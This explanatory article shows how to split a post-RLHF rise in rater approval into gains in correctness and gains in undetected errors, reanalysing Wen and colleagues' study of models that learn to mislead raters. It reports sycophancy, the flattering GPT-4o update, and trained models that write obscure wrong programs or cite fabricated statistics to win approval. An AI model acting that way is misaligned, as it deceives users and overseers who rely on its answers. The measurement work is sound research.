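# Splitting a rise in rater approval after preference training into more correct answers and more undetected errors

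## Approval, correctness and the four outcomes of a rating

Preference training adjusts a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) according to human judgments of its answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To see whether the training helped, developers often ask people to rate answers from before and after it, and people often approve more of the later ones. Part of that rise can come from more correct answers, and part from wrong answers that raters now fail to catch. An approval figure combines the two, although only the first benefits people who rely on the model. Separating them requires knowing whether each answer was correct.

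### How preference training works

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score them with the reward model, and shift the language model toward the kind that scored well. The "initial model" is the language model just before preference training, and the "trained model" is the same model after it. Developers now combine preference training with other kinds of training, including one that uses automatic checks of correctness, for instance in mathematics. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style.

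Correctness affects the three steps only through the raters' opinion of it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, how a person with limited time rates it, and the automatic score that a reward model gives in place of that rating during training. Developers derive this score from human ratings, so if raters miss subtle mistakes or favor a confident tone, the score will tend to have the same weaknesses. In the paper's experiments, approval rose while correctness barely did. The harm comes mainly from weaknesses that the reward model and the raters share. A flaw found only in the reward model does less damage, because people can see the bad answers and reject them.

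*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized form of training. Training multiplies the initial model's probability of giving each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimization, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the initial model answers a question correctly half the time and gives a plausible wrong answer the other half. If the wrong answer has the higher reward, and β times the difference in reward is 1, its share rises from 50% to about 73%. If the correct answer has the higher reward by the same amount, its share rises to about 73% instead, since the formula does not take correctness into account. Approval could rise in both cases, as long as the raters like what the reward model scores highly.

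Both cases seem to occur in practice. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and, for each prompt, generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. This figure does not measure how often a chatbot gives in to its users, because the researchers instructed a model to produce both kinds of answer. But it suggests that the same reward can push a model toward the truth on some questions and away from it on others. A rise in approval would then reflect both more correct answers and more undetected errors.

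OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure of this general kind in a product. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals. In small tests, users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, found that it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it within days. The company suspects that several changes combined to cause this, so the clicks were probably only partly responsible. Its account doesn't include a count of wrong answers, so the episode is evidence that what users like can diverge from what serves them, but not that undetected errors increased.

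### Approval is a verdict on one answer

A rater sees one question and one answer, and approves the answer if they judge it, on its own, to be correct. The approval rate, A, is the share of all answers that raters approve. In some studies, raters instead give a score or a degree of confidence. The analyst then has to choose a cut-off above which a rating counts as approval, and use the same cut-off for both models. A thumbs-up also applies to a single answer, but it is a poor substitute for a judgment of correctness because a user may click it for an answer's friendliness.

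Much of the evidence about language models comes instead from pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the one they prefer. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Lambert notes that the industry uses this format extensively, both to evaluate models and to train them.

A win rate cannot be split into correct and mistaken approvals, because the rater only compares answers and does not accept or reject each one. Suppose raters prefer the trained model's answer to the initial model's in 70 of 100 comparisons. Both models could have been right every time, with the trained model giving better explanations, or both could have been wrong every time. Lambert makes the same point about training data, where the "chosen" answer is often just the better of those available and all of them may be incorrect.

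Someone who knows which answers were correct can still sort pairwise comparisons into those where both answers were right, both were wrong, or only one was right, and compute a win rate for each group. The last group shows how often raters prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. But a person using a chatbot normally sees only one answer, and a win rate doesn't measure how many wrong answers that person would accept.

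The same gap appears in the mathematics of reward models. The usual model of comparisons, named after Bradley and Terry, sets the probability that answer y beats answer y′ at

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The predicted choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 5 and 3 imply that the first answer wins about 88% of the time, and so do rewards of −5 and −7. This means no point on the scale marks where answers become acceptable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes a reward model trained on comparisons as "not an absolute measurement device".

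The remedy is to ask raters whether the answers are acceptable, as well as which they prefer. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) adds an "outside option" to the comparison, which lets the rater reject every answer shown. The paper fixes the reward for rejection at zero, so an answer's reward equals the log-odds that a rater picks it over rejecting everything. A positive reward means that the answer meets the rater's standard for that question, though raters can still accept an incorrect answer or reject a correct one.

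A more practical reason to keep the two measurements separate is that the rating format can change the judgment. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used language models as raters. The study rewrote the answer that a model had originally rated lower, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had the model judge again. The preference flipped in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, against 9% when the model scored each answer by itself. In a separate test with answers of matched quality, four judge models gave the two answers identical absolute scores in 85 to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of head-to-head comparisons. The size of the gap may well be different for human raters. Still, preferring an answer and judging it correct are different responses, and a change in one is weak evidence about the size of a change in the other.

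### Ground truth and the two-by-two table

To find out which approvals were mistaken, an analyst needs ground truth, a reference label that marks each answer as correct or wrong. For a program, the label can come from a thorough set of automatic tests. For a question about a long text, it can come from several careful readers with no time limit. The label must not come from the raters under study, because then every approved answer would count as correct and the analyst could not detect any rater errors.

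Human judgments can be either the ratings under study or the ground truth used to check them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat human verdicts as the ground truth because the rater they study is a language model. Wen and colleagues study human raters working under a time limit, and take their labels from untimed readers and program tests.

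Assume for now that every answer is either correct or wrong, which sets aside refusals and half-right answers. Each rated answer then has one of four outcomes:

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | Correct answer accepted (true positive) | Correct answer turned down (false negative) |
| **Answer is wrong** | Undetected error (false positive) | Error caught (true negative) |

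"Positive" always means that the rater approved the answer, even if the answer is wrong, just as a medical test can be positive when the patient is not ill.

Three rates describe the whole table:

- c, the correctness rate, is the share of all answers that are correct.
- t, the true-positive rate, is the share of correct answers that raters approve.
- f, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that raters approve.

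A false-positive rate of 0.40 means that raters approve 40% of the wrong answers. The share of all answers that are undetected errors and the share of approved answers that are wrong have different denominators, so they can differ from 40%.

The approval rate follows by counting. Out of N answers, cN are correct, and raters approve a fraction t of those, which gives ctN approvals. The other (1 − c)N answers are wrong, and raters approve a fraction f of them, which gives (1 − c)fN more. No other answers exist, so adding the two groups and dividing by N yields

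A = ct + (1 − c)f.

This relation is an identity, so it holds however raters reach their verdicts and however the model learned to answer. Statisticians have long used it for imperfect diagnostic tests, where t is called sensitivity and 1 − f is called specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship. Lee and colleagues derive it for language-model judges and warn that a reported improvement may come from the judge's errors rather than from a better model.

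The formula can be rewritten as A = f + c(t − f), so a change in correctness changes approval by t − f times as much. If raters approve correct and wrong answers equally often, then t = f, and the approval rate is the same however many answers are correct. For example, a rater who approves everything produces A = 1 for any model. With better but imperfect raters, approval rises with correctness, but less than one for one. Lee and colleagues describe a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so that A = 0.3 + 0.6c. For this judge, a rise of ten percentage points in correctness raises approval by six points. The approval rate overstates correctness when c is below 0.75 and understates it when c is above 0.75.

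### A running example

In a hypothetical example with 1,000 questions, the initial model answers half correctly. Raters approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so c = 0.50, t = 0.80 and f = 0.40.

**Before preference training**

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| **Wrong** | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| **Total** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

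The formula agrees with the bottom row: A = 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.60.

After training, the model answers the same 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. Raters approve 85% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so c = 0.60, t = 0.85 and f = 0.60.

**After preference training**

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 510 | 90 | 600 |
| **Wrong** | 240 | 160 | 400 |
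| **Total** | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

Here A = 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.75.

The second table needs its own check against ground truth. Suppose an analyst measured t and f on the initial model, then assumed they were unchanged when approval rose to 0.75. Solving 0.75 = 0.40 + 0.40c would give a correctness rate of 0.875, far above the true 0.60. Even if the same raters take the same care, t and f can change because they also depend on the answers being rated, and those answers have changed.

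Over the training run, approval rose by 15 percentage points, or 150 more approved answers per 1,000. The correctness rate rose by 10 points, the true-positive rate by 5 and the false-positive rate by 20. Each of these changes raises approval, so the 15-point gain alone doesn't show how much the answers improved.

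## Three exact ways to split an approval gain

In the running example, approval rose from 60% to 75% of answers. An analyst can divide those 15 percentage points in at least three ways. Each uses the same two tables and adds up to exactly 15 points, but the part credited to correctness ranges from 3.25 to 11 points. The results differ because in each method the analyst holds different quantities fixed and counts different changes as a contribution from correctness.

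### Counting outcomes

The most direct method follows from the formula for the approval rate, A = ct + (1 − c)f. The term ct is the share of all answers that are correct and approved, and (1 − c)f is the undetected-error share. If Δ stands for the trained model's value minus the initial model's value, then

ΔA = Δ(ct) + Δ[(1 − c)f].

Correct and approved answers went from 400 to 510 per 1,000, a rise of 11 points. Undetected errors went from 200 to 240, a rise of 4 points. Together they make up the 15-point rise in approval.

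Both parts of this outcome accounting are changes in counts, so it involves nothing hypothetical. It also describes the effect on people who act on every answer they approve. Per 1,000 questions, they now act on 110 more correct answers and 40 more wrong ones.

But the 11 points don't measure only improvement in the model, because the share of answers that are both correct and approved can also rise when raters approve a larger fraction of the correct ones. If the correctness rate had stayed at 0.50 while the true-positive rate rose from 0.80 to 0.85, that share would still have risen by 2.5 points.

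### Comparing approval with correctness

A rater who never made a mistake would approve the correct answers and nothing else, so the approval rate would equal the correctness rate. Real raters depart from this in two directions. When they approve wrong answers they push A above c, and when they reject correct answers they push it below. Replacing ct with c − c(1 − t) in the approval formula makes both departures visible:

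A = c + (1 − c)f − c(1 − t).

The change in approval is therefore

ΔA = Δc + Δ[(1 − c)f] − Δ[c(1 − t)].

In the running example, correctness rose by 10 points and undetected errors by 4. Wrongly rejected correct answers fell from 100 to 90 per 1,000, which adds 1 point to approval. Approval therefore rose by 10 + 4 + 1 = 15 points.

The last two terms of the formula for A make up the signed error, b = (1 − c)f − c(1 − t), which equals A − c. It is called signed because the two kinds of mistake offset each other. If undetected errors and wrongly rejected answers each made up 10% of all answers, b would be zero even though a fifth of the verdicts were wrong. In the example, b rose from 10 points to 15, so the approval gain exceeds the correctness gain by 5 points.

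Epidemiologists call this problem misclassification. It arises when they compare how common a disease is in two groups using an imperfect test. Here the two groups are the initial and trained models' answers, correctness corresponds to the disease, and the rater's verdict corresponds to the test. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* (2024) defines misclassification as non-differential if its probability is the same in both groups, and differential if it is not.

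Misclassification in approval is non-differential when t and f are the same for both models. The approval gain is then t − f times the gain in correctness, or 4 points of approval for every 10 points of correctness at the initial model's rates. This fits EFSA's general observation that non-differential errors tend to shrink an estimated effect, with some exceptions.

Differential misclassification, by contrast, can make the measured difference too small, too large or of the wrong sign. In the running example, t and f both rose, and a 10-point gain in correctness appeared as a 15-point gain in approval.

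The false-positive rate, f, may be the more suspect of the two rates. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference*, a study based on error rates in medical screening, attributes most of the bias in such comparisons to false-positive rates, and in particular to the difference between them. One likely reason is that most people screened are healthy, so the false-positive rate applies to nearly everyone tested. That reason doesn't apply to a model that is wrong about half the time. The false-positive rate still matters most in the running example, but only because it moved by 20 points while the true-positive rate moved by 5.

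Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, restates the identity for evaluations of language models, and credits its general form to Bross (1954) and Copeland and colleagues (1977). The study compares how often models make unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists under different prompts, with an automatic scorer to flag the claims. Let p be the true share of positives in a group, α the scorer's false-positive rate and β its false-negative rate. Each group then has a signed error

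b = α(1 − p) − βp,

and the measured difference between two groups misses the true difference by the difference between their signed errors. In Crayton's data, one apparent effect of 9.3 points shrank to 2.3 when a reference rater, itself a language model, replaced the automatic scorer.

The formula applies to preference training with p = c, α = f and β = 1 − t. The study's published error rates need a different conversion because a "positive" there is a response that the scorer flagged as containing an unsupported claim. A false positive is therefore a sound response that the scorer flagged, which corresponds here to a correct answer that raters rejected. If "correct" means free of unsupported claims, Crayton's false-positive rates correspond to 1 − t, the false-negative rates correspond to f, and the signed error changes sign. Using a high false-positive rate as f without converting it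 would make an overly strict scorer look like one that lets errors through.

Crayton also points out that equal error rates do not imply equal signed errors. If t stays at 0.80 and f at 0.40 while correctness rises from 0.50 to 0.60, undetected errors fall from 200 to 160 per 1,000 answers because fewer answers are wrong. Wrongly rejected answers rise from 100 to 120 because there are more correct answers to reject. The signed error falls from 10 points to 4, and approval rises by 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 points. So the signed error can change even when raters treat correct and incorrect answers the same way as before.

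### Separating the mix of answers from the approval rates

A method from demography does make this separation. One city can have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. In a 1955 paper, Evelyn Kitagawa showed how to divide the difference between two such rates into a part due to the makeup of the populations and a part due to the rates within each category. An approval rate can be divided the same way, with correct and wrong answers in place of age groups and t and f as the rates within them.

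For each category, Kitagawa's two-component formula multiplies the change in its share by the average of its two rates, and the change in its rate by the average of its two shares. Let a bar mark the average of the initial and the trained value, as in c̄ = (0.50 + 0.60)/2 = 0.55. The share of correct answers changes by Δc and the share of wrong answers by −Δc, so the part that comes from composition is

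t̄Δc − f̄Δc = Δc(t̄ − f̄).

Adding the parts that come from the two rates gives the whole change:

ΔA = Δc(t̄ − f̄) + c̄Δt + (1 − c̄)Δf.

In the running example, t̄ is 0.825 and f̄ is 0.50. Composition contributes 10 × 0.325 = 3.25 points. The rise in the true-positive rate contributes 0.55 × 5 = 2.75 points, and the rise in the false-positive rate contributes 0.45 × 20 = 9 points, which again brings the total to 15.

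It may seem odd that 100 more correct answers per 1,000 should explain only 3.25 points. The number of questions is fixed, so each added correct answer takes the place of a wrong one, and at the average rates raters would have approved half of those wrong answers anyway. Combining this split with the outcome accounting shows where the points go:

| Change, in points | From c | From t | From f | Total |
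|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct and approved** | +8.25 | +2.75 | 0 | +11 |
| **Wrong and approved** | −5.00 | 0 | +9.00 | +4 |
| **All approved answers** | +3.25 | +2.75 | +9.00 | +15 |

In the second row, undetected errors rose by only 4 points because two larger changes partly offset each other. The model gave fewer wrong answers, which removed 5 points, but raters approved a larger share of the remaining wrong answers, which added 9.

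Economists use a close relative of this method called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version in 1973, using regression to split gaps in average wages into two parts. One part reflects differences in the groups' characteristics, such as work experience, and the other reflects differences in how those characteristics relate to pay. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, worked out when the two methods give the same result. The outcome must be a yes-or-no variable, the explanatory variables must be categories, and the analyst must fit an ordinary linear regression to each group and use the same reference values in both methods.

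An approval table meets the conditions on the data, since approval is yes-or-no and correctness is a category. A regression that used the average coefficients as the reference would therefore reproduce the 3.25 points for composition and the 11.75 for the two rates together. The regression isn't necessary, though, because Kitagawa's method needs only the proportions, not the individual records, as Oaxaca and Sierminska note.

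### Interaction and the order of substitution

An analyst could use the initial model's values as weights instead of averages. Composition would then contribute Δc(t₀ − f₀) = 10 × 0.40 = 4 points, where the subscript 0 marks the initial model's values. The rates would contribute 0.50 × 5 + 0.50 × 20 = 12.5 points. The total would be 16.5 points, which is 1.5 more than the actual gain.

The difference is the interaction term,

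Δc(Δt − Δf) = 0.10 × (0.05 − 0.20) = −0.015,

or −1.5 points. It arises because the gap between t and f narrowed from 0.40 to 0.25, so an added correct answer was worth less approval after training than before it. Kitagawa also described a three-component version that keeps this term separate. On the running example it gives 4 + 12.5 − 1.5 = 15.

Someone who wants no interaction term must fold it into the other parts. One way is to replace the initial values by the trained ones step by step and record how approval changes at each step. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) shows, for two factors, that the original Oaxaca–Blinder scheme attributes the joint effect entirely to one factor or the other. In a step-by-step substitution, it goes to whichever factor changes last:

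| Order of substitution | Composition | Approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| **c first, then t and f** | 4.00 | 11.00 |
| **t and f first, then c** | 2.50 | 12.50 |
| **Average of the two** | 3.25 | 11.75 |

Kitagawa's averages give the same result as the bottom row. The range for composition widens if t and f change in separate steps. Composition accounts for 4.5 points if t changes first, then c, then f, and for 2 points if the order is reversed. The average over all six possible orders is still 3.25 points.

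Averaging over orders is called the Shapley rule, after a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each player receives their average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends an extension of the rule for economic problems in which the result depends on the order of the steps. Under the Shapley rule, the parts always add up to the total and the analyst doesn't have to choose an order, but the rule assumes that every order deserves equal weight.

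That assumption has a reasonable defense. In *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (1993), a manual for the US Census Bureau, Das Gupta relays Kitagawa's argument that composition and rates usually change together over a period, so their averages over the period are logical weights. In one of the manual's examples, the US birth rate fell from 19.435 per 1,000 people in 1940 to 15.899 in 1988. With 1940 as the standard, changes in birth rates at given ages account for 2.940 of the fall and changes in the population's age and sex structure for 0.620, which together exceed the total by 0.024. Averaging the 1940 and 1988 weights gives 2.928 and 0.608, which add up exactly. Das Gupta sees no reason to favor 1940 merely because it came first, and the same could be said of the initial model.

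Das Gupta adds that distributing the interaction doesn't change conclusions about the relative importance of the factors. This is clearly true of the birth rates, where the interaction is under 1% of the total. It is less reassuring in the running example, where the interaction is a tenth of the approval gain and almost half the size of the averaged composition part, although the approval rates still contribute far more than composition in either order.

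The choice of reference group can reverse the sign of a component. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) compared deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of a dataset of intensive-care patients. They ran the decomposition twice on each subset, once with men as the reference group and once with women. With linear regression, at least one component changed sign in 27 subsets, but only two of those reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. With TabPFN, a more flexible pretrained transformer, at least one component changed sign in 76 subsets, and 19 of those reversals were significant.

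One of the significant reversals involved patients with moderately raised heart rates, among whom the men's death rate was 3.5 points higher than the women's. Differences in the patients' measured condition on admission added 2.1 points to this gap with women as the reference, but reduced it by 0.7 points with men as the reference, though the 0.7-point figure on its own was not distinguishable from zero.

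The composition part of the change in approval has opposite signs in the table's two orders only if raters approve correct answers more often than wrong ones for one model and less often for the other. Suppose f had risen to 0.90 in the running example, above the true-positive rate of 0.85. Composition would then contribute 4 points at the initial rates and −0.5 at the trained rates. The approval-rate part can change sign under milder conditions. If t had fallen by 10 points and f had risen by 12, it would be +1 point for a model with 50% correct answers and −1.2 points for one with 60%.

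Quintero and colleagues object to the Shapley average because an average near zero can come from two small effects or from two large ones with opposite signs, and readers can't tell which from the average alone. They advise always reporting both directions, which adds only one line to a before-and-after comparison. The 4 points are how much approval would have risen if correctness had improved while raters kept approving correct and wrong answers at the old rates. The 2.5 points are how much approval the trained model would lose if its correctness fell back to 50% while the new rates stayed in place. The averaged 3.25 is a convenient summary, but it doesn't correspond to either scenario.

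### The same gain with three different shares

The three accountings give these results for the running example:

| Accounting | Credited to correctness | Other parts | Share credited to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes** | 11 | 4 from undetected errors | 73% |
| **Signed error** | 10 | 4 from undetected errors, 1 from fewer wrongly rejected answers | 67% |
| **Composition and rates** | 3.25 | 2.75 from t, 9 from f | 22% |

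A developer could write that correctness accounts for 73% of the gain, and a critic could write that it accounts for 22%, both using the same data and correct arithmetic. The share of the gain due to correctness depends on which accounting the writer uses. The composition figure also depends on the reference values, since the share is 27% at the initial rates and 17% at the trained ones, so a report of that figure needs to state both.

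Which accounting to use depends on the question. The outcome accounting shows what people end up relying on, because it divides the added approvals into correct and wrong answers. For someone who has used approval as a stand-in for correctness, the signed error measures how much approval overstated or understated the improvement. The split into composition and rates helps explain why approval moved, and it is the only one of the three that attributes none of the gain to t or f when neither has changed.

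We can check that last property on the earlier case, in which correctness rises from 0.50 to 0.60 with t fixed at 0.80 and f at 0.40. Approval rises by 4 points, all attributed to composition. Under the outcome accounting, the gain is an 8-point rise in correct and approved answers combined with a 4-point fall in undetected errors. Under the signed-error accounting, it is a 10-point rise in correctness combined with a 6-point fall in signed rater error. Correctness is therefore credited with 100%, 200% and 250% of the gain, respectively.

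Percentages above 100 are valid but hard to interpret. Das Gupta notes that percentages of the total are easier to interpret when the effects are positive, and suggests ignoring a negative effect's percentage and reading the effect in its original units. For approval gains it is safer to report points throughout, because undetected errors can fall while approval rises, which makes their contribution negative.

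### Why none of the splits is causal by itself

Das Gupta cautions that the effects in a decomposition describe associations, and that hidden forces behind the factors may produce the numbers. This applies even to the plain counts, since the 10-point rise in correctness could come from preference training or from other training that the developer did in the same period.

Readers are more likely to interpret the split into composition and rates causally than the others, because it involves hypothetical cases in which correctness changes but the approval rates don't. Such cases may be impossible to produce, because the false-positive rate depends on which answers are wrong, and the errors a model stops making as it becomes more accurate aren't usually a random sample of its errors.

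Suppose 100 of the initial model's 500 wrong answers contain obvious errors, which raters always reject, and raters approve half of the other 400. The false-positive rate is 200/500 = 0.40, as in the running example. Now suppose training corrects those 100 answers and leaves the other 400 wrong answers unchanged. Raters still approve 200 of them, but the false-positive rate is now 200/400 = 0.50. If t stays at 0.80, raters also approve 480 of the 600 correct answers, and approval rises from 60% to 68%.

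Kitagawa's formula attributes 3.5 of those points to composition and 4.5 to the higher false-positive rate. Yet the whole gain came from correcting mistakes that raters had already been catching. The number of undetected errors stayed the same, no wrong answer became more convincing, and no rater became more careless.

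## Recovering the components from a published study

Each of these splits requires c, t and f for both models, and a published study may not report all six values. An analyst can sometimes use other reported rates to calculate what is missing. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) give the changes in approval and rater error, which together with the change in correctness are enough for the outcome accounting.

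### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question originally had four answer choices. The researchers kept the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it, so random guessing would be right half the time. A choice counted as correct if it matched the verdict of three to five readers who had no time limit.

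The programming problems came from APPS, a set of algorithmic coding challenges. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

Both initial models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One was a version of Llama 2 that the researchers had first trained to imitate example answers and arguments. The other was a version of DeepSeek-Coder that they had trained on reference solutions. They then applied reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

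- **Task-specific QA:** a reward model that imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments of this kind.
- **General QA:** a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models.
- **Programming:** an automatic check of whether the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

The researchers designed the programming reward to resemble human ratings rather than learning it from them. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. Raters' verdicts correlated with true correctness at only 0.49. A program could therefore earn the full reward, and probably a rater's approval, without being correct.

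### How the raters judged the answers

Wen and colleagues used 35 freelancers from Upwork as raters for the reading questions and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering for the programs. They had hired 45 and 20 people respectively, but after a trial round they dropped those who were very inaccurate, careless or cheating, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. The remaining raters were probably harder to fool than an average user.

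Raters had three minutes to judge an answer to a reading comprehension question, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which model had produced an answer.

Raters gave their confidence that the answer was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. An "unsure" rating (50%) therefore counted as not approved, which was scored as a mistake only if the answer was correct. A rater who moved from "unsure" to "probably correct" (75%) on a wrong answer added to the false-positive rate without being certain.

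A stricter confidence cut-off would probably shrink the programming result more than the reading result. After the model's training, raters marked more wrong programs as correct mainly at 75% confidence, whereas they more often accepted wrong reading answers at 100%. The payments also discouraged raters from choosing "unsure", so the confidence levels are not reliable probabilities.

### A sample that needed reweighting

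Each comparison used 250 questions. The researchers drew 200 from those that both models had answered correctly or both had answered wrongly, balancing the two kinds, and 50 from those that only one model had answered correctly. They then weighted the ratings to undo this selection and estimate correctness, approval and evaluation error for questions in general.

Suppose both models were right on 30% of questions, both were wrong on 30%, and exactly one was right on the remaining 40%. That last group makes up only 20% of the sample, so its ratings get a weight of 2. The other two groups each make up 40% of the sample, so their ratings get a weight of 0.75. The weights correct the mix of questions, but 50 questions then determine 40% of every overall rate, which makes those rates less precise than you would expect from 250 questions.

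Wen and colleagues computed the false-positive rates without these weights. They used only the questions that both models answered wrongly (the both-wrong set), so that raters judged errors on the same questions before and after training.

### The published rates

The main results are as follows, with changes in percentage points in brackets:

| Set-up | Approval | Evaluation error rate | False-positive rate, both-wrong set |
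|---|---|---|---|
| **Task-specific QA** | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% (+15.6) | 41.0% → 65.1% (+24.1) |
| **General QA** | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% (+7.4) | 46.7% → 70.2% (+23.5) |
| **Programming** | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% (+14.4) | 29.6% → 47.9% (+18.3) |

The paper's abstract gives the first false-positive change as an increase of 24.1%, which is a difference in percentage points. Relative to the starting rate of 41.0%, the increase is 59%.

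Wen and colleagues report that correctness barely changed, falling by 1.8 points in the general QA set-up. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) disputes whether the training set-up was realistic. It gives general QA correctness as about 52% before training and 50% after, and the initial programming model's correctness as roughly 35%.

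### Deriving the undetected-error share

We can recover the components by combining the approval rate with the evaluation error rate, E, which covers all the questions. Multiplying the false-positive rate by the share of wrong answers may be inaccurate, because the published false-positive rates cover only the both-wrong set, and raters may have treated other wrong answers differently.

A rater's verdict is mistaken if they reject a correct answer or approve a wrong one, so

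E = c(1 − t) + (1 − c)f.

Adding this to the approval rate, A = ct + (1 − c)f, gives

A + E = c + 2(1 − c)f.

This works because each correct answer is in exactly one of A and E, depending on whether the rater approves or rejects it. An undetected error is in both, because the rater approved it and was mistaken to do so. A wrong answer that the rater catches is in neither.

Rearranging this gives the change in undetected errors:

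Δ[(1 − c)f] = (ΔA + ΔE − Δc)/2.

Subtracting E from A instead gives the change in correct and approved answers:

Δ(ct) = (ΔA − ΔE + Δc)/2.

In the running example, approval rose by 15 points, correctness by 10, and the evaluation error rate by 3, from 30% to 33%. The formulas show that undetected errors rose by (15 + 3 − 10)/2 = 4 points and approved correct answers by (15 − 3 + 10)/2 = 11 points. These match the direct counts.

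The formulas hold only if E measures disagreement between the human verdict and the ground truth. The paper's symbolic definition of E uses the training reward instead of the human verdict, but this looks like a mistake, because the text describes a human error rate and the main results use real raters.

### What the approval gains consisted of

Wen and colleagues did not publish this split. The figures below come from putting their published changes into the two formulas, first with no change in correctness and then with a change of three points either way. In each cell, the first number is the change in undetected errors and the second is the change in correct and approved answers, both in points:

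| Set-up | Correctness falls by 3 | Correctness unchanged | Correctness rises by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task-specific QA** | +12.3, −6.3 | +10.8, −4.8 | +9.3, −3.3 |
| **General QA** | +9.9, −0.5 | +8.4, +1.0 | +6.9, +2.5 |
| **Programming** | +15.9, −1.6 | +14.4, −0.1 | +12.9, +1.5 |

Each extra point of correctness lowers the change in undetected errors by half a point and raises the change in correct and approved answers by the same amount. The two changes always add up to the approval gain, apart from rounding. With the reported 1.8-point fall in correctness in general QA, undetected errors rose by 9.3 points and correct and approved answers by 0.1.

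Uncertainty about correctness has little effect on the main result. Undetected errors rose unless correctness rose by at least ΔA + ΔE, which is 21.6 points in task-specific QA, 16.8 in general QA and 28.7 in programming. Increases that large would contradict the paper's finding that correctness barely changed. In general QA and programming, nearly all of the approval gain came from wrong answers that raters now accepted.

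Task-specific QA had the smallest approval gain of the three, 6.0 points, even though undetected errors rose by more than in general QA. They rose by about 108 per 1,000 answers, but raters also approved about 48 fewer correct answers per 1,000, which offset almost half of the increase. Because correctness stayed at about 52%, the drop in approved correct answers corresponds to a fall of roughly 9 points in the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate doesn't show this fall because it covers only wrong answers.

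The error rate of 58.5% in that set-up is higher than raters would get by tossing a coin for every verdict (50%) or, if 52% of answers were correct, by approving everything (about 48%). An error rate above both c and 1 − c is only possible if raters approve wrong answers more often than correct ones. If t were at least as high as f, E could be no higher than c(1 − t) + (1 − c)t, which is a weighted average of c and 1 − c. With half the answers correct, an error rate of 58.5% means that f exceeded t by 17 points.

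The paper gives examples of these undetected errors. For one programming problem, the initial model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clear structure helped raters find the mistake. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, but its nested loops were hard to follow, so raters relied on their own tests, all of which it passed. Both programs are wrong by the ground truth, so this pair adds one undetected error without changing the number of correct answers. On a reading question about open-access publishing, both models chose the same wrong answer, but the trained model supported it with fabricated statistics, which a rater cited as a reason for agreeing.

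### How precise the figures are

The false-positive rates rest on fewer questions than the 250 might suggest. If half of the 200 questions with matching correctness were in the both-wrong set, each rate comes from about 100 answers. Treating the ratings as independent, with one rating per answer, the 95% margin for the change is

1.96 × √[f₀(1 − f₀)/100 + f₁(1 − f₁)/100],

where f₀ and f₁ are the rates before and after training. This comes to about 13 points in all three set-ups. The rise is then somewhere between 11 and 38 points for task-specific QA, between 10 and 37 for general QA, and between 5 and 32 for programming. With only 70 questions the margin would be about 16 points, which still leaves all three rises above zero, though only just for programming.

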